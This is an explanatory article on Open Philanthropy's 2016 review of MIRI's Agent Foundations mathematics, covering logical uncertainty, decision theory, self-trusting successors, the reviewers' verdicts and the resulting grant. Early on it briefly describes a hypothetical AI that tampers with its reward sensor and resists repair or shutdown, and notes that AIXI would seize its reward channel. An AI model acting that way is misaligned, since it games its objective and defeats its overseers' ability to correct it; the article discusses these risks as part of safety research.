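# Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's agent foundations research, and why MIRI later gave that research up

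## MIRI, its mathematical research agenda and the funder that reviewed it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From 2013 its main activity was mathematical research, which it later named Agent Foundations, on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. An agent here is any system that takes in information and acts in pursuit of a goal. MIRI hoped this theory would help with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, while deciding how much to give MIRI, had technical advisers and academics review some of this research. The reviews left Open Philanthropy with strong reservations about the research. The team that did the work is no longer at MIRI.

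### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to how to keep such AI friendly to people. Yudkowsky was its only researcher until 2004, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, and up to early 2013 the institute did some research and a lot of public outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

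The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012 and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations (MIRI, 2013). It had also handed its courses in rational thinking to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality, so its remaining work was research.

In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) sorted the open problems of friendly AI into "philosophy problems", which were still too confusing for anyone to state precisely, and "math problems", which a mathematician could start on immediately. It chose to work on the math problems in 2013, partly for practical reasons. Good philosophical work was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician can take an interest in a well-posed problem without sharing MIRI's views about the future of AI. As evidence, MIRI noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented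 on one of its draft results within hours of it going online.

The MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gathered the problems into a single document, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in which they set out six research topics and argued for starting on them early. MIRI added the phrase "Agent Foundations" to the title only in July 2016. According to *Revisions*, MIRI's log of changes to its papers, it had by then published a second agenda, on systems descended from present-day machine learning, and wanted to keep the two apart. MIRI was still a small organisation. Open Philanthropy put its spending at $1.65 million in 2015 and its budget at about $2 million a year in 2016.

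### The funder

Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a branch of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell recommends charities backed by strong evidence, but the new branch was free to consider anything. It worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who supplied the money. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and was still part of GiveWell when it reviewed MIRI (Karnofsky, 2017, *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*). It is now called Coefficient Giving (2025) and says it has given over $4 billion on behalf of Tuna and Moskovitz.

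Three Open Philanthropy staff members made the decision about MIRI. Nick Beckstead, the programme officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for risks from advanced AI, did much of the work of assessing the research agenda. The third was Holden Karnofsky, the executive director.

By then AI was one of the funder's main concerns. It looked for causes that were important, neglected and open to useful work. In his 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. By "transformative" he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He worried about misuse by governments or terrorists, and about accidents. His example of an accident was a system trained to maximise a reward signal. If capable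 enough, it might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then to stop anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would formally solve the problem its designers had set, but presumably not in the way they wanted.

For years, Karnofsky's main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance. He changed his mind partly because he now took the twenty-year scenario seriously and partly because of conversations about specific technical problems. The problems he listed in 2016 came mostly from machine learning, such as teaching a system what people value or making it robust to unfamiliar inputs. One item, a better theoretical understanding of the properties a powerful AI system should have, was broad enough to include MIRI's work.

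*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's earlier survey of the field, records that GiveWell staff had been talking to MIRI since 2011. Open Philanthropy credits those conversations with helping to make AI risk a focus area. But the two organisations disagreed about the size of the danger. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take measures to prevent one, and on that view there is less need for new foundations. Open Philanthropy described MIRI as putting an unusually high probability on such accidents and as pessimistic about finding general safety measures.

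### Four problems in designing a reliable agent

Soares and Fallenstein divided alignment into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, giving it a good goal, and making sure it lets people correct it when they have made mistakes. They called work on the first "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. Four of their six topics fell under HRAD, as did all the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016.

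MIRI had an unusual way of picking problems. *MIRI's Approach*, a July 2015 post, proposed looking for whatever would remain unsolved even if the task were far easier than it is. One example is a program with a simple goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write it, even for a computer the size of Jupiter or one with unlimited computing power. MIRI wanted to find out what was missing besides faster hardware and cleverer shortcuts.

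**Induction by an agent inside the world.** The agenda started from two idealised models that come close to a brute-force recipe for intelligence. The first is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. An idealised forecaster sees a string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must predict the next digit. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the string. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The forecaster discards every program that conflicts with the string so far and predicts the next digit using the combined weights of the rest. After 010101, the short program "keep alternating" easily outweighs the longer "alternate six times, then print only 1s", so the forecaster bets on 0. No real computer could carry this out, since the list of programs is infinite, but it defines exactly what good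 prediction would be.

The second model, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, extends the first to an agent that acts. On each turn AIXI reads an input, part of which is a reward, and writes an output that affects what happens next. It scores every possible plan by taking each program *p* that fits the history so far, multiplying the total reward the plan would earn if *p* were the world by 2^(−length of *p*), and adding up the results. It then follows the plan with the highest score.

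Both models place the agent outside the world it studies, connected to it only by a channel for data. A real AI system runs on a physical machine that is part of that world. Someone trying to work out why a small room keeps getting warmer has to count their own body as a source of heat, but AIXI has no way to include itself in its account of the world. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should replace Solomonoff's method for an agent that is part of the world it studies. This meant asking which possible worlds contain the agent and what makes one of them simpler than another.

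Their second complaint was that AIXI maximises a number arriving through its input channel. It will seize that channel if it can, much like the system in Karnofsky's example. An agent meant to make real diamonds must instead count the diamonds in its model of the world, and keep counting correctly after it learns that the carbon atoms in the model consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

**Decision theory.** Suppose two rival shops use identical copies of a pricing program, and each copy must decide whether to cut prices. If both hold their prices, each shop makes $2,000 a week. If both cut, each makes $1,000. If only one cuts, it makes $3,000 and the other makes nothing. A program that uses standard causal reasoning treats its rival's choice as fixed and considers only what its own choice would change. Cutting then earns an extra $1,000 whatever the rival does, so both programs cut and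 each shop makes $1,000. But identical programs cannot choose differently, so the only possible outcomes were $2,000 each or $1,000 each.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle of game theory, played against a copy of oneself. It is easy to say that copies should cooperate, but hard to turn that into a general rule. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether the other shop still counts as a copy if it runs the same method in a different programming language, or behaves the same way only 98% of the time. A more basic problem is that a program that follows fixed rules will take exactly one action, so comparing its options requires saying what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. No existing theory gave a satisfactory account of that.

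**Logical uncertainty.** Someone with the complete blueprint of a complicated machine may still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because tracing its path through the ramps and levers would take too long. Similarly, the definition of pi determines every digit, but a sensible person who has not calculated a very distant digit would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and so must give each possibility a probability of 0 or 1.

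Real reasoners are nearly always in the position of the person with the blueprint, such as when they think through the effects of a plan or guess what a piece of software will do. In its agenda, MIRI asked what probabilities such a reasoner should give to unproved mathematical statements and how it should revise them as it calculates further. Most of the results Open Philanthropy reviewed concern this topic.

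An AI system that improves itself, or designs a successor more intelligent than itself, cannot predict everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would not be smarter. The system's trust in the successor has to rest on something general, just as a patient who cannot check a surgeon's every cut in advance relies on the surgeon's training. Soares and Fallenstein called this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge.

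They studied it first in formal logic, where it runs into a famous obstacle. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for deriving proofs from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. (An inconsistent system can prove anything, its own consistency included, so a proof of this kind would not be worth much anyway.)

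Suppose an AI system acts only when it has proved the action safe, and it is considering whether to build a smarter successor with the same axioms and the same policy. To approve the plan, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share axioms, it would have to prove that its own proofs are always right, and therefore that it never proves a contradiction, but Gödel showed that it cannot prove this.

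A theorem by Martin Löb makes the problem worse. If a system can prove the sentence "if I have a proof of P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that trusted itself in this way about every P would therefore prove every P, including false ones. The parent can safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then the axioms get weaker with each generation. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that this might look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical systems will reason with probabilities, but they replied that many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

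### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

MIRI's basic reason for this work was that people who build a very powerful AI system without a principled account of how it reasons will make mistakes, and even a few may be too many. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the point with a 2002 experiment, as does MIRI's 2015 post. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. One of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features the researchers thought relevant would not have revealed this possibility. Tests catch only the failures that the testers' model of the situation allows for, and a smarter search will find more solutions that the model leaves out.

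Soares and Fallenstein concluded that designers need to understand precisely what problem a system is solving and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Understanding why the system should work has to wait until it exists, but they thought work on understanding the problem could begin at once.

They did not expect anyone to run the resulting ideal algorithms, and they used chess as a comparison. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, and it was nearly another half century before a machine beat the world champion. But chess programs approximate that search, and without the idea of it nobody could explain why a given shortcut should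 work.

The agenda conceded that engineers have often built things before understanding them, and that poorly understood methods might be enough to produce a smarter-than-human system. It treated this as a reason to hurry, because the theory might not be developed in time without a deliberate effort.

Most of the later dispute over the agenda's relevance is about the weak point in this case, the step from "designers need to understand the system" to "designers need this kind of understanding". MIRI itself called it controversial to claim that solutions to its problems would help whatever form advanced AI took. In the same post, MIRI noted that researchers were already advancing deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well. One can accept the lesson of the radio experiment and still doubt that a theory of ideal reasoners would reveal much about what happens inside such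 a network.

### Two programmes with separate endings

MIRI has since retreated from two different lines of research, which accounts of its history often confuse. One is the Agent Foundations agenda described here, which Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 and whose team left MIRI in 2024. The other is a set of engineering-heavy, mostly unpublished projects that MIRI started in 2017, after the review, and declared largely a failure in 2020. No reviewer had seen these projects. The 2020 announcement was about them, though it is sometimes read as MIRI admitting that the mathematics had failed.

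## How the 2016 review was run and what the funder concluded

The largest grant Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI in 2016 was $1.5 million a year for two years. It would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers, so the funder needed to know whether the research was good enough to expand. Open Philanthropy found this hard to judge because MIRI worked outside academia, its problems did not always belong to a recognised subfield, and few people clearly had the background to assess them.

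Karnofsky had reached a similar view of AI risk in general. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, an Open Philanthropy essay from the same year, he wrote that the relevant expertise did not belong to any mainstream field. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issues than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy therefore had to find people to judge MIRI on a subject where MIRI's staff were among the best informed.

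### Choosing the papers

MIRI sent the funder five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought especially noteworthy. One was about reflection. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had written software that lets a proof-checking program reason about proofs made by a close copy of itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty. In an unfinished draft, Vadim Kosoy tried to define the best possible guess at an answer that would take too much computation to work out. Two papers written mainly by Scott Garrabrant gave methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explained that one method respects the logical relations between statements, so two statements that cannot both be true get probabilities that add up to at most 1. The other picks up patterns, such as the even spread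 of the digits of pi. The last item was logical induction, which grew out of attempts to combine the two methods. MIRI presented this result in person because it had not yet written it up.

| Item | Form at the time | Reviews by advisers or staff | External reviews | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Conference paper, 2015 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
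| *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy) | Unpublished draft, 2015 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares) | Paper, 2016 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor) | Paper, 2016 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | Result presented in person, 2016 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The funder had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know whether one more hire would be likely to contribute anything. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. These criteria suited a decision about paying for new researchers, but they were less suitable for judging MIRI's progress on its agenda since 2013, because the funder had deliberately given less weight to earlier work. The sample also missed two of the four topics in highly reliable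 agent design, since none of the five items was mainly about decision theory or about induction by an agent inside the world.

MIRI's own list was slightly different. Soares had counted the two Garrabrant papers as a single result, because he was interested in the difficulty of reconciling their methods. His fifth choice was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns agents that have to predict one another. That autumn, he wrote in MIRI's fundraising thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that the funder had declined to review this paper because it did not meet other criteria. The reason may have been that Christiano had co-written an earlier paper on the same line of work.

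In the same thread, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, was surprised that it had not sent the papers that would look best to academics. Soares replied that MIRI had published only ten papers directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. He said that to show off technical skill, he might have replaced the two Garrabrant papers with the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch. The sample was therefore probably a rather harsh test of MIRI's ability, but it was a fairer test of the agenda's relevance, since MIRI had chosen results that it thought mattered.

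### Who judged what

Four technical advisers acted as internal reviewers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four items in detail. The funder also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. By its account, two of these reviewed each of the three written papers on logical uncertainty, and one reviewed the paper on reflection, for which qualified reviewers were particularly hard to find. That makes seven reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy does not explain the difference. Logical induction had no external reviewer, partly because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey heard the presentation and each wrote a review.

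Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described the two groups' jobs in an email that Soares reproduced. The external reviewers would assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He specifically excluded the question of whether the results reduced AI risk. The advisers would judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merits, and then how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk.

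The questionnaires in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) follow this division. Open Philanthropy asked external reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and suggested answers ranging from a month's work by a graduate student to six months' work by one of only a few people in the field. It asked the advisers whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, whether the paper helped to overcome it, and how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant to future machine learning systems. It also asked them how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI.

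The outside academics could help Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's progress, but Open Philanthropy did not ask any of them whether the research would make AI safer. It relied on its advisers and staff for that.

Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, mainly its relevance to safer AI, and talked with MIRI staff many times. Some of that effort was wasted. According to Soares in the forum thread, Dewey wrote up his understanding about halfway through, and the write-up revealed many misunderstandings. Soares blamed himself for not checking sooner.

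After the reviews came in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers spent a day discussing the quality and relevance of the research. Beckstead spoke with MIRI separately about its management, staffing and budget.

If the funder's figures are right, the process produced 17 reviews. Open Philanthropy published nine of them anonymously, five external and four internal, all on the three papers that were already public. It withheld every review of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction. Only three of the four advisers let the funder publish their reviews, so one internal review of each of the two Garrabrant papers is also unpublished.

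Reviewing a single paper can reveal a gap in a proof, or show that a competent student could have found the result in a few days. It gives much weaker evidence about whether a line of research will matter in the long run, since an early theory may produce dull papers before it leads to a good idea, and an impressive proof may have no use. The separate reviews were also poorly suited to the Garrabrant papers, because Soares thought neither was very interesting without the other.

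Soares had warned Open Philanthropy in advance about the limits of the reviews, but the two sides understood the warning differently. He later said Open Philanthropy seemed to think he was playing down only the external reviews. He had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence about MIRI's output, and that even the advisers would have to discuss technical details with MIRI to see why it valued the papers. MIRI was therefore surprised when the internal reviews carried significant weight in the decision. Soares called this an honest miscommunication. Beckstead had invited him to say if he thought the exercise was a waste of time and to suggest something better. Open Philanthropy said it saw no compelling alternative to add to the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

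### How independent the advisers were

The four advisers worked on AI safety, and the approaches the funder asked them to compare with MIRI's included their own. In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) noted that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed research on the safety of machine learning systems, and that the funder had expressed interest in supporting such work. At the time, Olah was at Google Brain, Amodei at OpenAI, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Steinhardt at Stanford.

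Qualified people with no stake in the question would have been hard to find, since anyone who had thought seriously about AI safety was likely to favour some approach to it. But agreement among four people who have just written a paper together counts for less than agreement among strangers would, because their opinions are not independent.

Some of them were also personally close to the funder. In a disclosure published with its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) said that Amodei and Christiano, both by then at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure does not establish whether the same was true during the MIRI review. The MIRI grant page now has no such disclosure, but this proves nothing either way because, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing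 these statements in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones.

MIRI had connections to the review too. Lewis pointed out that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before, and he struggled to imagine a hearing that was fairer or more favourable to MIRI. None of the known personal ties gave anyone an obvious reason to be hostile to MIRI. The more serious problem is that the people who judged the agenda's relevance mostly belonged to one small circle with similar ideas about how to do safety research. This objection applies less to the external reviewers' opinions of the papers.

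### The two conclusions

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on the Agent Foundations agenda, and that the agenda had "little potential" to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it would consider supporting. Later on the same page, it wrote "limited potential" instead. It called its judgement about the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" and said it was not confident that it fully understood the research. It planned to publish its detailed reasoning later.

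The reviewers generally found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the paper on reflection was a notable exception and Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. The funder also asked its advisers how much work the five items represented in total. According to its summary of their discussion, an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce a similar amount in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

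This comparison became the harshest line in the funder's assessment, but it covers only five selected items from MIRI's work. Lewis agreed with much of the funder's criticism but thought this selection made the comparison unfair. The comparison also includes logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work but which only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed. Still, even if the estimate were doubled to allow for the papers left out, the amount would not be impressive for an organisation with MIRI's budget.

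Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the research among the reasons the funder did not give more in 2016.

The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought solutions could be useful but hard to reach, and some thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively. They agreed most strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

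This scenario mattered a great deal to the funder. Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away, but he treated a 20-year window as urgent for a philanthropist because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results. In his Open Philanthropy essay on AI as a philanthropic opportunity, he wrote that AI would have been a lower priority that year if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years negligible. The advisers therefore had least hope for MIRI's work in the scenario that had done most to make AI a priority. Someone who expected a longer wait, or expected another method to replace deep learning, could accept the advisers' view and still think the agenda worth funding.

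Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. One reason the funder gave for doubting its own conclusion was that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and have a better sense of how MIRI could help with it. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people tend to think well of problems they choose to work on. His optimism is some evidence in MIRI's favour, though it is unclear how much of it came from understanding and how much from prior sympathy.

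### The grant and its conditions

Open Philanthropy decided against the $1.5 million a year, mainly because of its reservations about the research, and gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. That was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget and, according to MIRI, the largest grant it had ever received. Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for any yearly figure from nothing to $1.5 million, and picked the one it felt would best signal its attitude. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic groups, though not to the very strongest. It did not value MIRI's research alone as highly as those groups' work, but was also giving MIRI credit for its other contributions.

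One reason to give MIRI any money was that the review might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when almost nobody else did, and it was less likely than other groups to attract money from traditional sources. If its research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable. The funder also thought MIRI would bring more technical people into the field without drawing them away from places where they could do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. Finally, the funder wanted some researchers to focus on how standard approaches could fail, and MIRI seemed well suited to this.

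The research might also improve, since most of MIRI's researchers were fairly recent hires and MIRI planned to spend a significant fraction of its time on its newer machine learning agenda. The advisers had not reviewed this agenda thoroughly because very little work on it existed yet. The funder thought it might like the results better, but worried that MIRI would have less of an advantage in work closer to mainstream research.

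Other reasons for supporting MIRI had little to do with its current research. The funder knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the alignment problem from as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. MIRI had also given substantial early help to two organisations that the funder supported, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC. Its senior staff had put several times as much effort into the review as charities usually do when GiveWell pays them to take part in an evaluation. Open Philanthropy thought some payment for this was fair, and it expected to ask for much more of their time in future.

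Open Philanthropy also had complaints beyond the research. It said that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". In its view, this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on AI risk in case others associated them with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI staff, without giving examples. And it worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and, apart from the recently hired Jessica Taylor, almost no practical experience of machine learning. The funder's intuition was that safety research works best in close contact with the most advanced machine learning. This is close to the main point in dispute. MIRI wanted to help create more principled methods than those in use, so its distance from current practice was partly deliberate.

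Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year, because it thought steady support would help MIRI plan and most of the open questions would take longer to settle. It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case that the research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. Any one of these could be enough, so MIRI could keep its funding without persuading Open Philanthropy that Agent Foundations was useful.

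## What the reviewers said, paper by paper

Of the three papers with published reviews, the one on reflection impressed the reviewers most. The two on logical uncertainty impressed them much less, and one of those had gaps in its main proof. In September 2016 Soares answered 24 passages from the reviews one by one, conceding more than one might expect. His answers let readers follow both sides of most of the technical argument.

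### Reflection: a program that has to trust its successors

Higher-order logic (HOL) is the formal system behind a family of proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. Engineers also use them to prove that software does what it should. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) set out to make one of these programs accept the step from "HOL proves P" to "P is true". Gödel's theorem prevents HOL from justifying this step for its own proofs, so they used an outer copy of the logic to reason about an inner copy, and added an assumption to the outer one.

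The assumption is that an inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the whole numbers, that can't be reached from smaller sets. Collecting all the subsets of a smaller set gives a set that is still smaller than the cardinal, and so does merging a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets built below this size form a self-contained universe in which all the axioms of inner HOL are true. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already shown, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every such universe. Fallenstein and Kumar still had to show that a statement means the same inside the universe as it does outside. Their software proves this for almost any statement a user gives it.

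Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. A simple rule would allow only updates that leave the replacement mechanism unchanged. A more general rule would allow any update that comes with a proof that it is safe, whatever replacement mechanism it contains. Under that rule, the original system has to trust proofs about a version that will trust proofs about a later version, and so on.

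One inaccessible cardinal supports only one level of this trust, so Fallenstein and Kumar used a tower of them. Safe(*t*, *v*) means that version *v*, and any versions it installs, leave the file alone through *t* updates. C(*t*) is the assumption that there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The original system installs *v* only if it receives a proof that, for every *t*, C(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*).

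Suppose the system has to stay safe through three updates. Its designers check directly that it does not overwrite the file before its first replacement. They then need Safe(2, *v*) for every version *v* that it could install, and each such *v* came with a proof that C(2) implies Safe(2, *v*). The designers assume C(3), and the largest of the three cardinals gives them a universe that contains the other two. C(2) is true in that universe, so Safe(2, *v*) is true as well. Version *v* can approve its successor in the same way with C(2), and that successor can approve the last version with C(1). Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to get through, so the same argument works for every *t*.

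Gödel's incompleteness theorem still applies, so the designers must assume C(*t*) for every *t*, which Fallenstein and Kumar derive from the existence of an even larger infinity called a Mahlo cardinal. Set theorists often work with such assumptions but cannot prove them from the standard axioms. Logicians are still working out what assumptions are needed to certify a copy of one's own logic. In *HOL in HOL* (2026), the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL certifies a version of higher-order logic that lacks an axiom of infinity, but it needs an additional axiom to certify the full logic.

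The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported a tower of any chosen height in a general-purpose proof assistant. This reviewer also gave the highest estimate of difficulty in the reviews Open Philanthropy published. The reviewer thought about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, because it requires both advanced logic and skill in building software. One of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though the design decisions were harder to predict. The use of inaccessible cardinals was not new, since Bruno Barras had done something similar for another proof assistant, Coq, in 2010.

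Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to a working program, so the operating system was only an illustration. They also seemed not to have built a proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need to vet its updates. Kumar and colleagues did have a verified version of a proof assistant's core, but it was a separate program in a language called CakeML. The reviewer warned that the method might fail at scale in ways nobody could yet foresee, and advised building the next project around a case study whose benefit an expert programmer could see without having used a proof assistant.

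Soares agreed with this assessment. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, Fallenstein had wanted working software because researchers relying on theory alone might misjudge where the engineering problems were. The two had run into problems that the theory had not suggested. The next step was to build toy agents that reason this way, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. Soares reported that by September 2016 the project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development first.

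Both internal reviewers thought well of the paper but doubted that practical AI would ever face the problem it addresses. One expected that a system would not face the problem if it reasoned with probabilities and judged its own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. People trust their arithmetic because it has usually been right, without proof that it always will be. This reviewer also expected developers to train systems to reason well and then test their reliability. The reviewer still thought people could reasonably disagree, and rated the work "fairly typical", about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed.

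The other internal reviewer called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual. They expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. They thought systems that reason by proving theorems would probably arrive much later, if at all, and that there would be easier ways around the obstacle. Designers could add enough axioms to cover a fixed number of generations, or build the agent in modules and let it improve one module at a time, provided each kept some fairly weak properties.

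Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. He said that using a fixed number of generations would work in a sense, but would leave the underlying confusion about self-reference in place. He also denied that MIRI wanted to build AI out of theorem provers, and said that one aim was to encourage people who verify software to develop tools for programs that change themselves.

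He shared most of the reviewers' premises on the main objection. He thought practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the obstacle. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and used logic because it is the standard tool for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". But he argued that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that does not work, the rule of thumb probably will not work well either. This is a fair reply to someone who says only that real systems use rules of thumb, but it is weaker against the reviewer who expected trained systems, because people can train a system without having an ideal method in mind.

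### Inductive coherence: probabilities that add up

The two papers on logical uncertainty start from questions such as "What is the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi?" A probability assignment over mathematical statements is *coherent* if every theorem gets probability 1 and, when two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A coherent assignment cannot be unsure about the digit, because a long enough calculation would settle it. Coherence therefore describes what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, and no program can compute a coherent assignment.

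In earlier work, Abram Demski settled for a program that revises its probabilities in rounds and approaches a coherent assignment in the limit. This standard is too weak, because the program could give each of the ten possible values of a digit a probability of 0.9 until the round in which it finished calculating that digit.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) added a requirement about sequences of statements. Suppose a quick method writes out three statements for each number *n*, and arithmetic can prove that exactly one of the three is true. ("Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.) In round *n*, the program gives probabilities to the *n*th set of three, and the sum of those probabilities must approach 1 as *n* grows. The paper proves that a program meeting this requirement also meets it for sets of any other fixed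 size. For example, the program could give a probability to each of the ten possible values of pi's digit at position 10, then at position 100, then 1,000 and so on. The ten probabilities for each digit must eventually add up to nearly 1, even if the program has not had time to calculate the digit.

Two smaller conditions complete the definition. The probability of a contradiction must approach 0, and probabilities must converge along any quickly generated sequence in which each statement implies the next.

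The definition constrains the sum of the ten digits' probabilities, but it doesn't obviously prevent a program from assigning nearly all the probability to 7. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that they had no reason to expect their method to give each digit the sensible 10%.

They also gave an algorithm that satisfies the definition. In round *n* it generates 2ⁿ random bit strings, runs each as a program for 2ⁿ steps, and reads the output as a list of claims about which statements are true. It adds each list to a growing collection unless a proof of length 2ⁿ or less shows an inconsistency. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the collection. By round 10 the algorithm searches proofs up to 1,024 symbols long, and even a two-symbol alphabet has about 10³⁰⁸ strings of that length.

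One external reviewer, who was working on a related topic, thought the theorems seemed correct and found the general area exciting, but not the results. The algorithm's running time grows double exponentially, as 2^(2ⁿ), and the reviewer guessed that any other algorithm for the same task would be about as slow. The paper did not discuss this, although it was about reasoners who lack time to compute.

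The same reviewer asked how someone who must decide soon should use such a method. They would have to stop at an early round, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no general procedure could tell them how close the current probability was to its final value. The reviewer was right, because with such a procedure one could run the program on any statement until its probability was within a quarter of the final value. Every provable statement ends at 1 and every refutable one at 0, so this would separate the two groups. A standard theorem of logic shows that no program can do this for all of arithmetic.

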